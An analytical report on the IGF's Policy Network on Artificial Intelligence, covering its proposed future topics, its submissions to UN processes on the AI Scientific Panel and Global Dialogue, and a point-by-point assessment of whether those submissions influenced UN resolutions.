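The regional leads would address both presence and influence if they had real authority. The network did not say what they could decide or what counts as a region. If it used the UN's five regional groups, there would be ten leads, two from each, and the two for Asia and the Pacific would have to cover countries from Saudi Arabia to Fiji, presumably unpaid.

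Members supported the permanent track. At the Internet Governance Forum's *Multistakeholder Working Group Meeting V in 2025* (2025), participants raised the need for a more permanent structure, a request already in the slides for that call. The slides also suggested that PNAI run more pilots and "become a sandbox for governance". The brief kept the track but left out the sandbox, which might have produced clearer evidence that the network was worth making permanent.

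The members wanted PNAI to be a hub for coordinating AI work across the IGF but warned against turning it into "a bureaucratic coordination layer". PNAI relies on volunteers and one part-time coordinating team, so mapping other groups' projects would leave less time for its own research.

### Topics for later years

The members proposed 11 topics: education in the Global South, quantum technology, climate, knowledge and language diversity, health, cybersecurity, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, accessibility for people with disabilities, collective decision-making, youth leadership, and the future of human expertise.

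Most of the proposals concern uses of AI or fair access to it. The cybersecurity proposal is among the most specific. It covers indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data used to train a system. The accessibility proposal cites a working project that uses AI to produce simplified texts in African languages such as Swahili.

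The proposal on the Sustainable Development Goals misreports a 2020 study by Vinuesa and colleagues in *Nature Communications*. The proposal states that AI could speed up progress on nearly 80% of the goals, but the study counted the targets within the goals. It found that AI could help with 134 of the 169 targets but could also hinder 59, a figure the brief leaves out.

None of the topics covers military AI or the loss of control of advanced AI, where people can no longer correct a system or shut it down. The quantum proposal mentions "AI safety" in passing, and elsewhere in the brief the members name safety as a concern that IGF groups might share, but nobody proposed studying how governments should oversee the most capable models.

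This is a significant gap, though an understandable one, since volunteers put the list together from their own interests and many of them work on development, education or health. People in countries with no leading AI company would also suffer if an advanced system escaped control, and they have few other places to discuss what they want the leading companies to do. A network that wants to bring the Global South into decisions on AI therefore has a good reason to include the subject.

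### What has happened since

In 2026 the MAG reviewed more than 60 proposals for work between annual meetings and approved four policy networks, on AI, cybersecurity, digital inclusion and open digital infrastructure, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026). The proposals covered many subjects, not only AI, and PNAI kept its place as one of the four networks.

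The IGF's Best Practice Forums, which collected examples of what works in a given field, have also been "rebranded and merged" into the policy networks, the MAG's chair said in DotAsia's *Words to Action the Road to IGF 2026* (2026). PNAI should therefore look at practice as well as make recommendations. This could make its reports more concrete, but it also gives the same volunteers more work.

The MAG approved PNAI as part of the 2026 programme, but the Internet Governance Forum's summary of the June meeting in Nairobi records no decision to make it a permanent track.

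The 2026 cycle was also late to start. In 2025 the network had held three online meetings by early June. In 2026 the MAG named the facilitators only at the end of June, and in July the *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* page still described the new cycle as "launching soon". The page listed a May submission to the UN's Global Dialogue but no 2026 meetings. According to the page, the network would produce a new output document and members would help settle the priorities. The provisional focus was again PNAI's own role in making AI governance more inclusive, so the network could spend a second year largely examining itself.

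That page mentioned neither regional leads nor contributor data. It described the working group as "balanced across stakeholder, gender and regional groups" but gave no figures, although the network had recommended publishing them. Regional leads may exist, but prospective members would not find them on the page where they would look first.

The next opportunity to present results is the annual meeting in Nairobi from 14 to 18 December 2026. APC (2026), an international network of civil society groups, reports that the IGF expects more than 9,000 participants. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 Schedule* (2026), published on 5 December, lists 359 sessions. Neither a PNAI session nor a 2026 report has been confirmed.

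## What the network asked of the UN and what the UN decided

PNAI has made five submissions to other UN processes, which the Internet Governance Forum lists on the network's page:

- March 2024, to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the Secretary-General launched in 2023 to propose ways of governing AI.
- August 2024, to the negotiations on the Global Digital Compact.
- January 2025, to the consultation on two new bodies: the Scientific Panel, in which 40 experts assess research on AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and other groups.
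- October 2025, to WSIS+20, the UN's 20-year review of the summit process that created the IGF.
- May 2026, to the consultation on the first Global Dialogue.

The advisory body recommended an international scientific panel, according to IISD, a sustainable development institute. Member states agreed to create the Panel and the Dialogue when they adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024. PNAI had sent its comments on the Compact only weeks earlier, which left little time to change a text that governments had been negotiating for months.

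The January 2025 submission is the best test of the network's influence because PNAI made specific requests about how the Panel and the Dialogue should work, and member states adopted a detailed resolution on the same questions seven months later.

### The January 2025 submission

The volunteers drafted the text together, asked MAG members for input and then took another round of comments. The document is dated January 2025, but the UN accepted submissions only from 1 to 21 February, according to the timetable in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*.

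The IGF Policy Network on AI (2025) wanted the Dialogue to grow out of existing UN forums, "particularly the IGF", and suggested holding it each year in line with the IGF's annual meeting. Under its proposal, anyone could suggest topics and sessions, and the Dialogue could then recommend a "generally recognized minimum framework" for AI governance.

PNAI proposed an open call for Panel candidates and an independent committee, drawn from several sectors, to assess them and advise the Secretary-General. Panel members would serve three years, and about a third would rotate each year. A separate Multistakeholder Advisory Committee would support both bodies and review the Panel's choice of themes. The Panel would also have a formal mechanism for coordinating with the IGF.

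The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote on 26 August 2025. The table compares the resolution with PNAI's main requests.

| What PNAI requested | What member states decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Build the Dialogue on the IGF | A new Dialogue, with no mention of the IGF | Not adopted |
| Possibly hold it alongside the IGF | Alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit in 2026 and a UN science and technology forum in 2027 | Not adopted |
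| Independent multistakeholder committee to assess candidates | The Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the General Assembly appoints them | Not adopted |
| Multistakeholder advisory committee | None | Not adopted |
| Formal link between the Panel and the IGF | None | Not adopted |
| Three-year terms, with a third of members rotating each year | Three-year terms without rotation | Partly adopted |
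| Annual reports and shorter briefs | One report a year, plus thematic briefs when the Panel considers them necessary | Adopted |
| Open call for candidates | Open call with published criteria | Adopted |
| Disclosure of conflicts of interest | Disclosure by candidates, and by members throughout their terms | Adopted |
| Two co-chairs chosen by the Panel | Two co-chairs chosen by the Panel, one from a developed and one from a developing country | Adopted |

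Member states adopted the network's requests for ordinary features of an expert panel. They did not adopt the other five, each of which would have given the IGF or non-governmental groups a formal role.

Member states accepted the idea of attaching the Dialogue to an existing UN meeting, but decided that the Dialogue should alternate between Geneva and New York. That practically rules out the IGF's annual meeting, which moves between host countries. Neither PNAI nor the resolution explained how the Dialogue could alternate between those two cities and still be attached to the IGF's meeting.

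Another reason may lie in the Compact, where member states describe the IGF as the "primary multi-stakeholder platform for discussion of Internet governance issues". A government could read this as limiting the IGF to the internet, which would leave out many uses of AI, such as software in a hospital or a factory, that have little to do with how the internet is run. It can just as easily be read as a reason to hold the AI Dialogue at the IGF, as the forum's supporters do.

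All 40 Panel members serve from February 2026 to February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Without the rotation PNAI proposed, the Panel could lose all its experienced members at once if it continues after that, unless the General Assembly reappoints some of them.

Two other parts of the resolution are close to what PNAI wanted. One says the Dialogue should discuss using "existing United Nations and multi-stakeholder mechanisms" to help countries that lack AI skills and computing power. The June draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), did not include this wording, but the fourth revision in July did. The IGF would qualify as such a mechanism, as would many other bodies.

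The other is a weaker version of the minimum framework. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas". The July draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), would have had governments negotiate a declaration that other groups could endorse. Member states dropped the declaration but added that the consultations should take account of contributions from other stakeholders. PNAI can therefore contribute, but governments will decide on the common understandings.

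### Why a match does not prove influence

Other organisations made many of the same requests. Access Now (2025), a digital rights organisation, wanted the Dialogue to take place under the IGF, with a public call for nominations, rules on conflicts of interest and an independent nomination committee. CCIA (2025), a technology industry association, suggested holding the Dialogue during the IGF's annual meeting. It proposed that a steering committee with one or two members from each sector run the nominations, and that experts rotate periodically.

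The drafters would have received these ideas even without PNAI's submission. The comparison also suggests that lack of support was not why the IGF proposal failed, since a rights group and an industry group, which often disagree about regulation, both backed some version of it.

In their submissions, Access Now asked for at least two Panel reports a year, and PNAI asked for one, plus briefs. The resolution matches PNAI's request, but the same arrangement was already in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) of 28 February, which summarised ideas from talks with member states. Those talks began on 17 January, before the UN opened its form for submissions. A yearly report is also an obvious choice for a panel that has to present its findings at a yearly meeting.

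Some of PNAI's requests match the resolution because PNAI and the drafters used the same source. The network wanted the Dialogue to support the "interoperability and compatibility" of approaches to AI governance, and the resolution lists this among the Dialogue's subjects in almost the same words. PNAI took the phrase from the Compact, which member states had already adopted, citing the relevant paragraph.

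#### How the selection process changed

Some ideas like PNAI's appeared in the negotiating drafts. The February elements paper included a committee to oversee the selection of Panel members. In March, Costa Rica and Spain, which led the negotiations, replaced this committee with two groups of experts, according to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy. The Secretary-General would appoint 20 people to an Expert Committee, and the General Assembly would elect 40 to an Advisory Committee.

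In May the drafters brought back a selection committee. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* describes an Independent Appointment Committee of 20 people, ten nominated by member states and ten appointed by the Secretary-General. Unlike PNAI's proposal, it reserved no seats for business or civil society. By June the drafters had dropped the committee, and governments kept the final vote on the Panel's membership.

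A plan to stagger later appointments to the Expert Committee was also dropped. Under the March draft, the committee's first members would have served two years instead of three.

The drafts do not record who proposed each change. PNAI, Access Now and CCIA may have persuaded the drafters for a while before governments overruled them, or some governments may have wanted a committee from the start.

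#### A better match, with the same problem

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), which represents businesses, commented on the March draft paragraph by paragraph. It wanted the Panel to summarise existing research rather than do its own. It also objected to calling the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", because this might suggest separate meetings for governments and everyone else, and proposed "governments and all relevant stakeholders" instead.

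Both changes were in the May draft and stayed in the resolution. This is stronger evidence of ICC's influence than any available for PNAI's, because ICC asked for specific edits to a text and the drafters then made them. But ICC had taken its preferred phrase from the Compact, and CCIA and Access Now had both asked in February for a Panel that relied on existing research, so the drafters might have made the changes without ICC's request.

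A distinctive proposal appearing in the next draft would have been a better sign that someone had read PNAI's submission. PNAI, for example, wanted members of the judiciary on the Panel, which neither Access Now nor CCIA suggested. Judges did not appear in that draft, and the resolution does not reserve places for them. A statement from a negotiator would be stronger evidence still, but PNAI has not published one.

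In its 2025 brief, the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) wrote that it had contributed to consultations "that have informed the GDC and WSIS+20 processes". That is a fair description of the consultations, but it does not show that PNAI's own contribution changed either outcome.

### WSIS+20

The network asked for less in its next submission, *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence input to the 20-year review* (2025). The facilitators welcomed the draft's plans for AI research and training and offered PNAI as "a hub" for both, citing its links with national IGFs, members of parliament, judges, young people and UN agencies.

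Most of these links belong to the IGF as a whole. The facilitators did not say what training PNAI would provide, how many people it could reach or how much the training would cost.

In December 2025 the General Assembly made the IGF permanent through resolution 80/173. *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), by DENIC, which runs Germany's .de domain, describes the work to implement that decision. Permanence was a major success for the IGF's supporters, but it does not count as a match for PNAI's submission, because the facilitators had offered PNAI's services there and had not asked for the IGF to be made permanent.

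Resolution 80/173 made the IGF a more secure host for PNAI but did not give the network the role it had offered to take on, as a hub for research or training. PNAI's page for 2026 cites the resolution as part of the context for its work and reports no new role of that kind.

### The first Global Dialogue

By May 2026, the questions of where to hold the Dialogue and who would select the Panel had been settled for the time being. In its *PNAI Submission* (2026), the IGF Policy Network on AI (PNAI) no longer asked for the Dialogue to be part of the IGF, but it wanted the two to be connected. The Panel could present its findings to the IGF, and PNAI and the national IGFs could tell the Dialogue how AI rules were working locally.

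This request is more realistic, because the Panel's members could speak at an IGF meeting without any change to the resolution. It would also use PNAI's contact with people who see how a policy works outside the capital, which a government delegation in Geneva may lack.

PNAI's substantive proposals were bolder. It wanted "red lines" against harmful practices such as subliminal manipulation and social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour. It wanted independent checks on AI systems in addition to companies' assurances. It also proposed that the Dialogue prepare for a Global Pact on AI Governance and set up working groups to produce model guidelines and audit tools.

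These proposals are in some tension with PNAI's warning against "parallel structures", because working groups that write policy briefs on AI would do much the same job as PNAI. The network also accepted that binding harmonisation "may not be feasible" but did not explain how governments would enforce the red lines without it.

The Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and representatives of over 1,000 organisations outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

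The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement that the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified. The first is that AI could help development but also carries wide-ranging social and economic risks. The second is that unequal access to computing power, data and skills still divides countries. The third is that human rights, especially children's, need protection throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so countries need more cooperation and "interoperable approaches".

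PNAI had made several of these points. The network wrote that help for developing countries must go beyond access to computing power and data, which is quite close to the co-chairs' wish for countries to build "capacity, not access alone". But this argument is common in development policy, and PNAI was probably not alone in making it to a meeting of that size.

The same applies to interoperability, which the OECD (2026) also promoted in its input to the Dialogue. PNAI was also not alone in recommending the IGF, since a civil society submission described in the Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI Calls for Inclusive, Rights-Based AI Governance Ahead of UN Global Dialogue* urged the Dialogue to learn from the IGF and WSIS.

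None of the four areas includes red lines, a global pact or permanent working groups, and none names PNAI or the IGF. The fourth presents the UN itself as the place to bring existing initiatives together. These omissions are only weak evidence that PNAI had no influence, since four broad points of agreement leave little room for anyone's specific proposals. But nothing in the four areas suggests that PNAI shaped the result.

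The clearest sign of attention from outside the UN is a short notice, CADE's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence calls for implementation-focused UN AI governance process*, which summarises the submission, including its red lines. The notice does not show that any negotiator used the submission.

### A useful channel or a duplicate voice?

In January 2025, PNAI made the case for its own role by arguing that the UN should build on existing structures to avoid "process proliferation" and keep costs down. The UN could consult many people through the IGF without creating another body.

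This could matter a great deal to small organisations. The UN's questionnaire for the 2026 Dialogue had at least ten open questions, with up to 300 words for each answer. A ministry or a large company can have staff answer them, but a small disability group in The Gambia may have nobody to do it. One of its members could instead join a PNAI call and add a paragraph on the problem they know best.

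The case against PNAI is that the UN can hear from these people without it. Any organisation could fill in the form in 2025, and several made the same main requests as PNAI. Some organisations also contribute both through PNAI and separately. Derechos Digitales, for instance, has had staff in PNAI's working group and also published the *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, which called for AI discussions to feed into the IGF "as the main forum". Someone reading both the letter and PNAI's text might count them as two independent endorsements of the IGF.

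Some of PNAI's own proposals would also have required new UN structures. In the same submission in which it warned against proliferation, PNAI asked for a selection committee, a Multistakeholder Advisory Committee and a dedicated secretariat. There were reasons for each, but the final resolution relies on existing UN staff, so a government worried about cost could have found it closer to PNAI's principle than PNAI's own plan.

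Which view is right depends on whether PNAI brings in people who would not otherwise reach the UN. This is unclear from its submissions, which do not list the contributors or identify which of them had also responded through their own organisations. PNAI could easily include both details in its next submission.

It will have a chance to do so soon. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, will lead the consultations on common understandings. They will probably receive many general appeals for inclusion and interoperability. Evidence from national IGFs about a particular rule that failed, and whom it harmed, would be harder for them to get elsewhere.
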